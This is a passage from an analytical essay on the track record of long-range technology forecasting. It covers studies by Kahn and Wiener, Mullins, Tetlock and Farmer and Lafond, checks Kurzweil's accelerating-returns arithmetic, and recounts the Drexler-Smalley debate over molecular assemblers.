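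Kahn and Wiener were much worse at calibrating their confidence than at forecasting computers. They wrote that they could find a responsible person who would call each item in their first table highly likely by 2000, and that they would probably endorse all but 5 to 10 per cent of those judgements. Muehlhauser considered whether they could have meant something weaker, and noticed a second table of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If the items in the second table were less likely than those in the first, every item in the first must have had a probability above 83 per cent. Two tables sorted by likelihood are also hard to reconcile with Kahn and Wiener's statement that they were not trying to predict "any particular aspect of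 the future".

Overconfidence this large would have been expensive for anyone who acted on the list. A government that puts the chance of a danger arriving at 90 per cent should be willing to pay twice as much for protection as one that puts it at 45 per cent.

It is hard to name a decision that either exercise changed. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, reported that public and private planners had begun to look further ahead, though he was promoting the method he credited with making this respectable. Kahn and Wiener thought predictions beyond five or ten years were usually too uncertain to guide policy directly. They said long-range studies were mainly useful as background for studies of the next five to ten years, which could influence policy.

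### Larger collections of forecasts

Other researchers have pooled forecasts from many authors, which reduces the risk of generalizing from one unusual book. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the specific subject did not help at all. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which supports what Dertouzos said about time-sharing and the Arpanet.

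Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, analysed about 300 technology forecasts and tested nine attributes that might affect accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference, with quantitative methods and shorter horizons giving more accurate forecasts. However, the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, even if not on time. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This fits the difference between claiming that a technology is feasible and forecasting when it will arrive, although a claim with no deadline is easier to satisfy because the event can happen at any time.

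The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Those about computers and robots again did better than the rest, which Fye and colleagues could not explain from their data. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army's research laboratory found a similar pattern in 2018, when they assessed predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the overall accuracy to be quite high, and highest for technologies that gather and process information.

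The broadest study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), covers technology, population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment. Mullins's team took 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents, including both of the 1960s lists, and could establish the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years.

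By this test, 152 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded. Kahn and Wiener had 12 successes out of 32, and Gordon and Helmer had 11 out of 61. Success rates by subject ranged from 41 per cent for population to under 20 per cent for the economy. Success rates by method ranged from 48 per cent for quantitative trend analysis to 16 per cent for expert opinion, excluding two methods that produced fewer than ten forecasts each. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's report, so the low rate for expert opinion may show only that their panels did badly, perhaps because they took on harder questions.

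More surprisingly, the success rate barely changed with the horizon. Forecasts ten years ahead succeeded 34 per cent of the time, those 11 to 20 years ahead 33 per cent, and those more than 20 years ahead 36 per cent. The test allows larger errors at longer horizons, so these rates don't show that accuracy stops falling after ten years. A forecast 30 years ahead, for example, may miss by nine years in either direction. If ten-year and thirty-year forecasts pass equally often, the typical thirty-year forecast misses by about three times as many years. This is close to the pattern in Gordon and Helmer's panels, where disagreement also grew in proportion to the horizon.

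Open Philanthropy, the American grant-making organisation that commissioned the study, found serious faults in it. The team treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, so it marked some reasonable forecasts as wrong. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the team counted it as 13 years off because the antennas had been in place since 1972. A 1978 forecast that 55.2 per cent of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990 failed because the rate had reached 55 per cent in 1985, even though the actual 1990 figure, 58.5 per cent, was fairly close to the forecast. The organisation advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

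### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser had commissioned Mullins's study while working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives seven reasons why such collections teach so little. The most basic is vague wording. Gordon and Helmer's science panel agreed that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but never said how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Their panel also predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

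Some old forecasts are precise enough to check. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the true figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 was about 4 per cent too high. Both concern quantities that scientists and governments measure regularly, which may be why the forecasters could be precise. A record limited to checkable forecasts will therefore contain too many about slow, well-measured trends and too few about inventions. Mullins's team tried to score vaguer forecasts too, and most of their 435 forecasts needed some interpretation. The team was puzzled by a 1964 prediction that soldiers would have light personal rocket weapons by 1984, because armies had used the bazooka since 1942.

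Muehlhauser's other reasons are these:

- Some claims are precise, but nobody kept the data needed to check them.
- Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so it is impossible to tell whether being right half the time was good or bad by their own standard.
- There is usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple continuation of the trend.
- Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check.
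- Few studies can show which factor made one forecast better than another.
- The old questions may differ from the ones that people need to answer now.

The most serious problem is that nobody asked informed readers in 1967 how likely they thought Kahn and Wiener's hundred items were, so there is no baseline for judging the score. Getting 45 right was impressive if those readers would have given the items an average chance of 20 per cent, but Kahn and Wiener chose badly if the readers would have said 60 per cent.

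Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view in a 2022 essay called *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He paid researchers to score old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did well and Heinlein badly, and Karnofsky concluded that the record gives no strong reason to dismiss long-range forecasting. That is a fair answer to critics who say that such forecasts always fail. It doesn't show that planners should rely on a new forecast, because here too they can't tell in advance how accurate the forecaster will be.

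### Political and economic forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions before the outcomes were known. In the project behind *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts gave probabilities for a fixed set of outcomes, usually three. They judged, for example, whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same, or whether a ruling party would lose its majority. Tetlock could therefore compare the probabilities with the results, and the experts' accuracy with chance.

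He used two scores. Calibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so if events that people call 80 per cent likely happen 60 per cent of the time, the gap is 20 points. Discrimination measures how well people separate the events that happen from those that don't. The table converts the scores that Open Philanthropy reports into approximate percentages, using Tetlock's explanation of the scale.

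| Forecasters | Horizon | Gap between probability and frequency | Variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts | Mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts | 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts | Mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out", and critics of long-range forecasting often repeat this. Muehlhauser points out that the decline was smaller than this suggests. Experts lost about a fifth of their ability to discriminate, and their calibration barely changed. More strikingly, nobody could predict much even one or two years out, and the experts had only a small advantage. If Kahn and Wiener gave their innovations a 90 per cent chance and 45 per cent came true, their gap was 45 points, about three times that of Tetlock's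 experts.

The 2005 book could not test long horizons, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 with horizons of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Building a nuclear weapon takes years of visible work on reactors or enrichment plants that specialists can study, while a border can move after a sudden political collapse.

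All of these questions are about politics or economics, not about when someone will invent a machine. The results are probably more informative about how governments and markets will respond to a technology than about whether it will work. They are still relevant to planning, because correctly forecasting an invention is of limited use to someone who misjudges the response.

For some economic variables, forecasters can at least estimate their uncertainty fairly well over very long horizons. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested statistical models at horizons of up to fifty years, using historical data from many countries. For each forecast they calculated a range that should contain the true value 68 per cent of the time. For inflation and for growth in income per person and labour productivity, the ranges from several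 of the models contained the true value at close to that rate in the median country.

In Mullins's study, by contrast, economic forecasts had the worst record. The two findings are compatible, because Mullins's team mostly scored specific claims about what would happen by a given date, while Lunsford and West checked only whether the truth fell inside a range. A range that reflects the real uncertainty can be too wide to settle a decision. A government can't work out how many power stations it will need in forty years from a range that runs from stagnation to rapid growth, but it can use that range to reject a plan that works only if growth is rapid.

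## Trend curves and how error grows with distance

Quantitative trend analysis had the best success rate of the main methods in Mullins's study, and Kurzweil's case for long horizons depends on it. This technique, trend extrapolation, forecasts by continuing a measured rate of change into the future. Kurzweil applied it to technological progress as a whole and trusted the trend for a century. The statisticians who have tested the technique on old data chose much narrower quantities and worked out how wrong their forecasts were likely to be.

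### The law of accelerating returns

People usually assume that progress will continue at the pace they have recently seen. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) calls this the "intuitive linear" view and argues for a "historical exponential" view, in which the pace keeps rising. The two are easy to confuse because a short piece of an exponential curve looks almost straight.

Kurzweil expects the pace to rise because of feedback: engineers use the best tools of one stage to build the next, and people invest more money in a technology as it becomes better value. He argues that every approach eventually runs out of room for improvement, but another then takes over. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. They used five successive approaches, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and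 improvement continued through every change. The computing speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966 and, by his estimate, every year by 2001.

Kurzweil then applied the idea to technology in general. He held that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade. From this he concluded that a century of progress at today's rate would take only 25 years, and that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at that rate. Both claims also appear in his 2005 book.

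These figures are easy to check. If today's rate is one year of progress per calendar year, the rate after *t* years is 2^(*t*/10). Adding up the progress over *T* years gives

(10/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1), or about 14.4 × (2^(*T*/10) − 1).

| Calendar years | Rate at the end (today = 1) | Years of progress, by the formula | Years of progress, by Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.6 | 24 | 20 |
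| 21 | 4.3 | 47 | 40 |
| 25 | 5.7 | 67 | 100 |
| 30 | 8 | 101 | – |
| 100 | 1,024 | About 14,800 | 20,000 |

A century of progress therefore takes 30 years, not 25. Both of Kurzweil's larger figures can be reproduced by counting each decade at the rate reached only at its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the next five years another 40, for a total of 100. The figures for 14 and 21 years, from Kurzweil's 2005 book, are inconsistent with the 25-year claim in the same chapter. Going from 40 years of progress by year 21 to 100 by year 25 would require 60 years of progress in the last four years, which is fifteen times today's rate, when the rate should be only about five times today's by then.

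The slip makes a difference of only five years. The doubling time matters much more. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, a century of progress takes 43 years, and the twenty-first century contains about 900 years of progress, one-sixteenth of what the formula gives for a ten-year doubling. Choosing between these figures requires measuring the rate of progress.

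### Measuring the rate of progress

Kurzweil's own measure, given in the endnotes to his book, is the time a new communications technology takes to reach a quarter of the American population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. He concluded that adoption times were halving about every nine years, which is close to his figure of a doubling every decade.

The nine-year figure comes from a single step, from the mobile phone to the Web, during which adoption time fell by 7.4 per cent a year. Over the 94 years from radio to the Web, it fell by an average of 1.6 per cent a year, halving about every 44 years. At that pace, a century of progress would take around 60 years. Kurzweil preferred the latest step because he thought the acceleration was accelerating, and his figures do rise from each step to the next. But there are only five steps, and the Web could spread quickly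 because millions of households already owned a computer and a telephone line.

A discussion at Econlib (2005), an economics website, translated Kurzweil's claim into productivity growth rates. If productivity grew by 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005, it should grow by 7 per cent a year in the decade to 2015 and by 14 per cent a year in the decade to 2025. American labour productivity has grown by less than 2 per cent a year since 2005. Official statistics miss free services and better quality, as a defender of Kurzweil could point out, but they would have to miss more than ten percentage points of growth a year to explain the gap in the decade to 2025.

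Progress could also mean the growth of human knowledge or well-being. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* points out that if progress in this sense doubles every ten years, people made as much of it between 1992 and 2002 as in all of earlier history. This is slightly unfair to Kurzweil, who thought the acceleration had been slower in the past. He estimated that the twentieth century's progress equaled 20 to 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. But the 1990s would still account for about seven of those years, roughly a third of the progress in a century that also produced antibiotics, airliners and nuclear power.

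The claim makes sense for computing speed per dollar, since each doubling adds as much as all the previous ones together. Knowledge and well-being have no agreed units, so nobody can establish that they double every ten years or every fifty. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L* that nobody could sustain such growth in practice. He may be right, but a limit on the growth of knowledge or well-being is hard to test without a way to measure them.

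### Moore's law and Wright's law

Statisticians have made more progress with the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. Two simple rules describe how such costs fall. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. It is based on Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Wright's law, which dates from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

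Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules and four others on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to data from before some past date and comparing its forecast with what followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A more elaborate rule that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so bad that the researchers dropped it.

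Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If total production grows as e^(*gt*) and, by Wright's law, cost falls as production to the power −*w*, then cost falls as e^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of *wg*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

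For a government, though, the two laws have different implications. If Moore's law is the true cause, costs fall with time whatever anyone does, so a government can save money by waiting. If Wright's law is the true cause, costs fall because people produce more, so a government that buys solar panels early makes them cheaper sooner. A confident forecast of cheap solar power can then be partly self-fulfilling, as in Collingridge's hedging circle. The historical data don't show which law is at work, because they include few cases in which production fell.

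Nagy and colleagues also found that other technologies, such as beer and offshore gas pipelines, follow the same kind of curve as information technologies but improve much more slowly. This supports Kurzweil's claim that exponential improvement is widespread, but not his claim that its rate keeps rising. Constant exponential rates were enough to make useful forecasts over the periods the researchers tested.

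### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors in such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by some average amount, plus or minus a random shock, and the next year starts from the resulting value, so the shocks accumulate.

Suppose that a forecaster has *m* years of data and looks *τ* years ahead, and that *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the error in log cost is

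*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term is the accumulated effect of *τ* future shocks. The second comes from estimating the average yearly fall from only *m* years of data. That estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and an error in the yearly rate becomes *τ* times as large after *τ* years, which multiplies its variance by *τ*². When *τ* is greater than *m*, error in the estimated trend adds more variance than future shocks do.

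The cost of solar modules gives realistic numbers. Its logarithm fell by about 0.10 a year, with a *K* of about 0.15. The table assumes 20 years of data.

| Horizon | Expected fall in log cost | Typical error (one sigma) | Central forecast, as a share of today's cost | Range with about a two-thirds chance | Chance that cost is below today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 | 0.15 | 90% | 78–106% | 74% |
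| 10 years | 1 | 0.58 | 37% | 21–66% | 96% |
| 20 years | 2 | 0.95 | 14% | 5–35% | 98% |
| 30 years | 3 | 1.30 | 5% | 1–18% | 99% |

Forecasts of module cost become less precise the further ahead they look. In this table, the top of the range is about three times the bottom at ten years and about thirteen times at thirty years. But the expected fall in cost grows faster than the error, so a forecaster can be more confident that modules will be cheaper in thirty years than that they will be cheaper next year.

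These estimates assume that the trend lasts. In more than 6,000 hindcasts that Farmer and Lafond made for 53 technologies, at horizons of up to 20 years, the average squared error was about twice what the simplest model predicts, partly because good years tend to follow good years. Doubling the variance lowers the chance that modules are cheaper to 89 per cent at ten years and 95 per cent at thirty.

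They also began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity. Its cost had risen, and for several decades American forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three. Removing such technologies is reasonable in a study of improving ones, but they used the full record to decide which were improving, and a forecaster partway through that record doesn't know which trends will last. The table therefore somewhat overstates how well a forecaster can predict the direction of costs.

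Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices. They estimated about a 5 per cent chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, when they cost 82 cents a watt. Their trend implied a price of about 27 cents a watt by 2024. Modules sold on the world market for around 10 cents that year. The forecast correctly predicted that prices would fall, and although the actual price was less than half the predicted one, it was still within their method's 95 per cent range.

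Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, so their future costs are harder to predict precisely. With 20 years of data and a ten-year horizon, the two-thirds range for the cost of a transistor would span a factor of about six. For DNA sequencing, whose cost fell much faster and less steadily, it would span a factor of about 600. Rees was right that rapid change makes the future harder to specify, but the chance that sequencing gets cheaper over those ten years would still be above 99 per cent. This helps explain why Kahn and Wiener could do so well on computing.

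### Kurzweil's dated forecasts

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, described life in 2009, 2019 and later years in enough detail for others to score it. Kurzweil scored the 2009 predictions himself and counted 89 of 108 as entirely correct and another 13 as essentially correct, by which he meant that they would come true within a few years.

Volunteers were much less generous. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the same material into 172 statements and had nine people rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site, was even harsher. Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 assessors, and Slashdot reported the results. In the table, the volunteers' figures are shares of all their individual ratings.

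| Who scored | Year forecast | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Armstrong's first group | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 2019 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's score is so much higher mainly because of how he interpreted his own predictions. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, gives several examples in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil had written that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. He counted this as correct because some such displays existed, and replied that he had never called them common. He also counted a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common, although a 2008 market survey projected that they would have only about a quarter of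 the memory market, and 6 per cent of the rest, by 2015. A prediction that comes true as soon as one example exists is closer to a feasibility claim than to a timing forecast, and is much less useful to anyone planning a product or a law.

Rennie also questions Kurzweil's best-known success. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that people would use portable computers to reach libraries and information services over networks. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. So the prediction was right, but an informed reader could have made it from what was already in use in France.

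The volunteers' scores have faults too. Some statements were vague enough that a hostile reader could mark them false. Many also depended on the same trend and so tended to be right or wrong together, which means the 105 statements amount to far fewer independent tests. Even so, Armstrong considers a 30 per cent success rate much better than chance for claims this specific, and concludes that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at judging his own record. That conclusion seems fair. The lower score for 2019 is also what we would expect if errors grow with the horizon, although different people judged different statements.

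Many of the missed predictions were too early rather than wrong. Kurzweil expected self-driving cars on special roads by 2009, and a driverless taxi service opened to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. One commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that several software predictions for 2019, such as live captions and translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the few years before then. The same commenter thought Kurzweil had done worse on hardware and biology, even though his best trend curves were for hardware.

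Kurzweil expected a computer costing about $4,000 in 1999 money to perform 20 million billion calculations a second in 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, and puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold. Graphics cards would have narrowed the gap to a few hundredfold. A thousandfold gap would develop over twenty years between computing that doubles every year, as Kurzweil assumed, and computing that doubles every two years. He was right that computers would become far cheaper to use, but his error in the slope, the second term in Farmer and Lafond's formula, grew over those twenty years.

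### Weight-loss drugs, 2003 to 2021

Kurzweil's reply to James Watson in 2003 shows how hard it is to judge even one date. Watson had said a drug that lets people eat freely was fifty years away, and Kurzweil said five to ten. Kurzweil was thinking of RNA interference, which he described in Scientific American. It switches off a gene by blocking the messenger molecules the gene produces. One target was the fat insulin receptor gene from the mouse experiments, which controls how fat cells store fat. Kurzweil expected drugs for people to be in official tests within several years.

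Five years later the drug was no closer, and Kurzweil was promising it within ten years (Econlib, 2008). Both of his deadlines have passed, and no approved drug lets people eat without limit and stay slim. Taken literally, his predictions were wrong. Watson's prediction can't be judged the same way yet because its deadline is 2053.

But most people who wanted such a drug hoped to control their weight, and by that standard Kurzweil's forecast was better than Watson's. Semaglutide arrived 18 years after the exchange, which was eight years after the end of Kurzweil's range and 32 years before Watson's date. It works by imitating a gut hormone, not by blocking the gene Kurzweil expected drugmakers to target.

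Neither man needed to look fifty years ahead to find the approach that worked. In 2003 exenatide, an earlier drug that acts on the same hormone receptor, was already in late trials for diabetes, and American regulators approved it in 2005. A survey of the drugs then in trials, including those for other diseases, might have come closer to the answer than an extrapolation of the pace of biology. Faster tools can help researchers find a promising gene sooner, but a weight-loss drug trial still has to follow patients for a year or more.

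A forecast date that is too early can also do harm. According to Econlib, the economist Gary Becker suggested that obesity may have risen partly because people expected a drug to cure it soon. This is speculative and hard to test, but if Becker was right, people who trusted a ten-year forecast in 2003 would have waited at least eight extra years for help.

### What a cost curve leaves out

Cost curves forecast the price of something that already exists. To anticipate a danger, a planner also needs to know what people could do with the technology at a given price, which the curve doesn't show. For example, only an experiment could reveal that uranium releases more than one neutron when it splits, which makes a nuclear chain reaction possible. A physicist in the 1930s could have charted the falling cost of producing neutrons for years without learning this.

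Unit cost also leaves out changes in the product. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures a technology's performance, and that a transistor in a modern chip behaves quite differently from an early one sold separately. A product's price may not track the features that make it dangerous.

Even when an outcome depends on more of the same thing, forecasters have to choose a threshold to get a date from the trend. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity as a combination of a hardware trend and a guess about how much computing it would take to transform society. The guess has no data behind it, so the date could be badly wrong even if the trend is accurate.

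Other harms depend on what people choose to do once something is cheap. Anyone who followed the cost of reading DNA in 2001 could have foreseen that millions of people would eventually be able to afford a test. It was much harder to foresee that they would upload the results to family-history websites, and that in 2018 Californian police would use one of these sites to identify a murderer through distant relatives. People who had never taken a test lost some of their genetic privacy because a cousin had. A price chart would not have helped anyone predict this kind of response, which Dertouzos thought nobody could foresee.

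A curve becomes much more useful once someone knows both the mechanism and the threshold. Suppose that a dangerous process becomes affordable when its cost falls to about 14 per cent of today's level (a fall of 2 in logarithmic terms), and that its cost follows the same trend as the solar modules' cost. The central forecast puts this 20 years away, but the formula gives a 4 per cent chance that the cost will be that low in ten years, and about 11 per cent with the larger errors that Farmer and Lafond found in real data. Suppose also that protection takes ten years to prepare. Under the central forecast alone, work on it could wait ten years, but if even a 4 per cent risk of being unprotected is too high, it has to start now.

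## Molecular nanotechnology and the objection to speculation

In the 1980s, the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed the molecular assembler, a machine that would make objects by moving reactive molecules into exact positions so that each bonds where the design requires. Nobody had built one, so nobody could plot a cost curve for it. The assembler became one of the most disputed examples of a technology several generations away, and the dispute prompted a general objection to planning that far ahead, which is that studying machines that may never exist takes time away from existing problems.

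The word "nanotechnology" caused confusion because it came to have two meanings. Drexler popularised it as a name for assemblers and what they could make. Other researchers then applied it to almost any material or device with features smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), including the mineral particles in sunscreen. Drexler renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing", but people's fear of assemblers could still make them distrust products such as sunscreen.

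### Drexler's assembler

Living cells already contain something similar. A ribosome reads instructions copied from DNA and links amino acids into a protein in the right order. Drexler wanted machines that could do this with a far wider range of materials, including diamond. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, describes the main parts:

- A very small computer controls the work. Drexler sketched a mechanical one, with molecular locks in place of transistors.
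- A central store broadcasts each instruction to trillions of assemblers at once, so no single assembler holds the whole program. Switching off the broadcast stops them all.
- A molecular arm with a reactive tip picks up a fragment of a molecule and leaves it where a new bond should form.
- Sealed walls maintain a near vacuum around the arm and keep stray molecules out.

The proposal needs trillions of assemblers because each one works on a small scale. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. An assembler that placed a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond, while a trillion of them would take about 14 hours. Building a trillion machines one by one would cost too much, so Drexler's early proposal had assemblers copy themselves. An assembler made of a billion atoms could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Forty doublings would turn one machine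 into a trillion in about eleven hours.

The same arithmetic creates the danger, because if a self-copying machine escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, its copies would keep doubling in number until they ran out of material or something stopped them. Drexler warned about this in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), and the scenario became known as "grey goo". By 2003 he was proposing desktop factories with fixed arms and conveyors, which would contain no free-roaming replicators.

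### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. It means designing something that nobody can make with existing tools and asking whether it would work under well-understood physics. Since the designer can't find mistakes by testing a prototype, they choose parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate, assume unfavourable conditions and leave wide margins. If the design still works according to the calculations, something at least that good is possible, but this doesn't establish when it could be built, what it would cost or how to develop it.

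One early objection to assemblers was that heat would shake the arm too much for it to hit its target. Physicists can calculate how much an arm shakes. The typical displacement of its tip is

σ = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*/*κ*),

where *T* is the temperature, *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *κ* is the arm's stiffness, meaning the force needed to push the tip a given distance. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. If the shaking follows a normal bell curve, the tip will be off by 0.1 nanometres or more less than once in a million placements. A sufficiently stiff arm can therefore reach the right spot, whoever builds it and whenever they do.

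The calculation doesn't predict what the molecule will do once it is in position. Drexler likened his studies to calculations about nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project, and the comparison also illustrates this limitation, though he may not have intended it to. Szilard's neutron arithmetic was sound in 1933, but he knew of no element that could sustain a chain reaction. Drexler's mechanics may be equally sound, but the machine also needs a large set of reliable chemical reactions.

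### Joy's call to give up research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it calming. He recalls thinking that the abundance it predicted made it less necessary to solve so many problems in the present. Physicists then persuaded him that assemblers might not work, at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronic circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler's chapters on the dangers, which he had largely forgotten, and wrote in 2000 that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

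That period has ended without the breakthrough, and the reasoning behind the forecast was weak even in 2000. Making a molecule that switches a current produces a component, but it does not show that a machine can assemble molecules.

Joy's case for giving up some research depends less on the date. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, but he expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require mainly knowledge, so small groups could cause mass destruction. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so a single laboratory accident could spread. Drexler had suggested a shield of tiny machines that would protect living things as an immune system does. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the living world, and that nobody could build shields against these technologies in time. He concluded that the only realistic choice was to stop pursuing the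 most dangerous knowledge.

Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to the international ban of 1972. The precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built an enormous secret weapons programme. Joy admitted that nanotechnology would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, since companies would be developing it for sale.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

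The most prominent scientific critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. Drexler's book had drawn him into nanotechnology, and he became a leading advocate of a national research programme. In Scientific American in September 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work. By Kurzweil's account, Smalley pictured a machine with five to ten fingers that would hold and place individual atoms, and raised two objections to it. The fingers would be too fat to all fit around a single reaction, because they are also made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would stay bonded to the finger holding it.

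Drexler replied with an open letter. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), an article in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News, printed it with three further letters. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machine would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are held together by existing bonds. He argued that an assembler could do precise chemistry without fingers, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

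Smalley accepted the point about enzymes but argued that they work in water, so a machine that relied on them could never make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or titanium. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He overstated the need for water, because chemists had known since the 1980s that many enzymes also work in organic solvents with very little water, although no enzyme makes steel in those solvents either.

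Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, causing many side reactions. In his design, arms and conveyors would bring only the intended molecules together, at a chosen angle, and could do so about a million times a second. Smalley objected in his final letter that two molecules pushed together by a robot arm will react, but mostly in the wrong way. To get the right product, all the atoms involved have to move along a particular path, and an arm controls only a few of those movements. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and expected the reactions that worked to make "a very, very short list".

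Drexler was right about the fingers, and Smalley made little further use of them. The argument depends on the length of Smalley's list, which experiments would have to settle. Drexler and his colleagues had modelled some suitable reactions on computers, but that is far from a working chemistry. Smalley also claimed that by failing to provide a working strategy, Drexler had in effect admitted that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, because a machine that nobody has a plan for building may still be possible, even if it is unlikely to appear soon. Smalley had once made this point himself, in a remark that Drexler quoted back to him: scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

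Both men also had concerns beyond chemistry. Smalley feared that talk of dangerous nanobots would make the field lose its public support. Drexler thought false reassurance would eventually cause a worse backlash, and he wanted the United States and its allies to develop the technology before anyone could abuse it.

Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". He had recently spoken to about 700 school pupils near Houston, who had been invited to write essays on why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half of the thirty best essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the pupils were deeply worried about them. Thirty prize essays by enthusiasts are poor evidence of what children in general feared, and some of the worry may have come from Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a murderous swarm of nanobots, which had been published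 a year earlier. Still, the accusation was partly about honesty. Adults misinform children if they describe a possible technology so vividly that the children take the description for a forecast of when it will arrive, even if the physics is right.

### The April 2003 hearing

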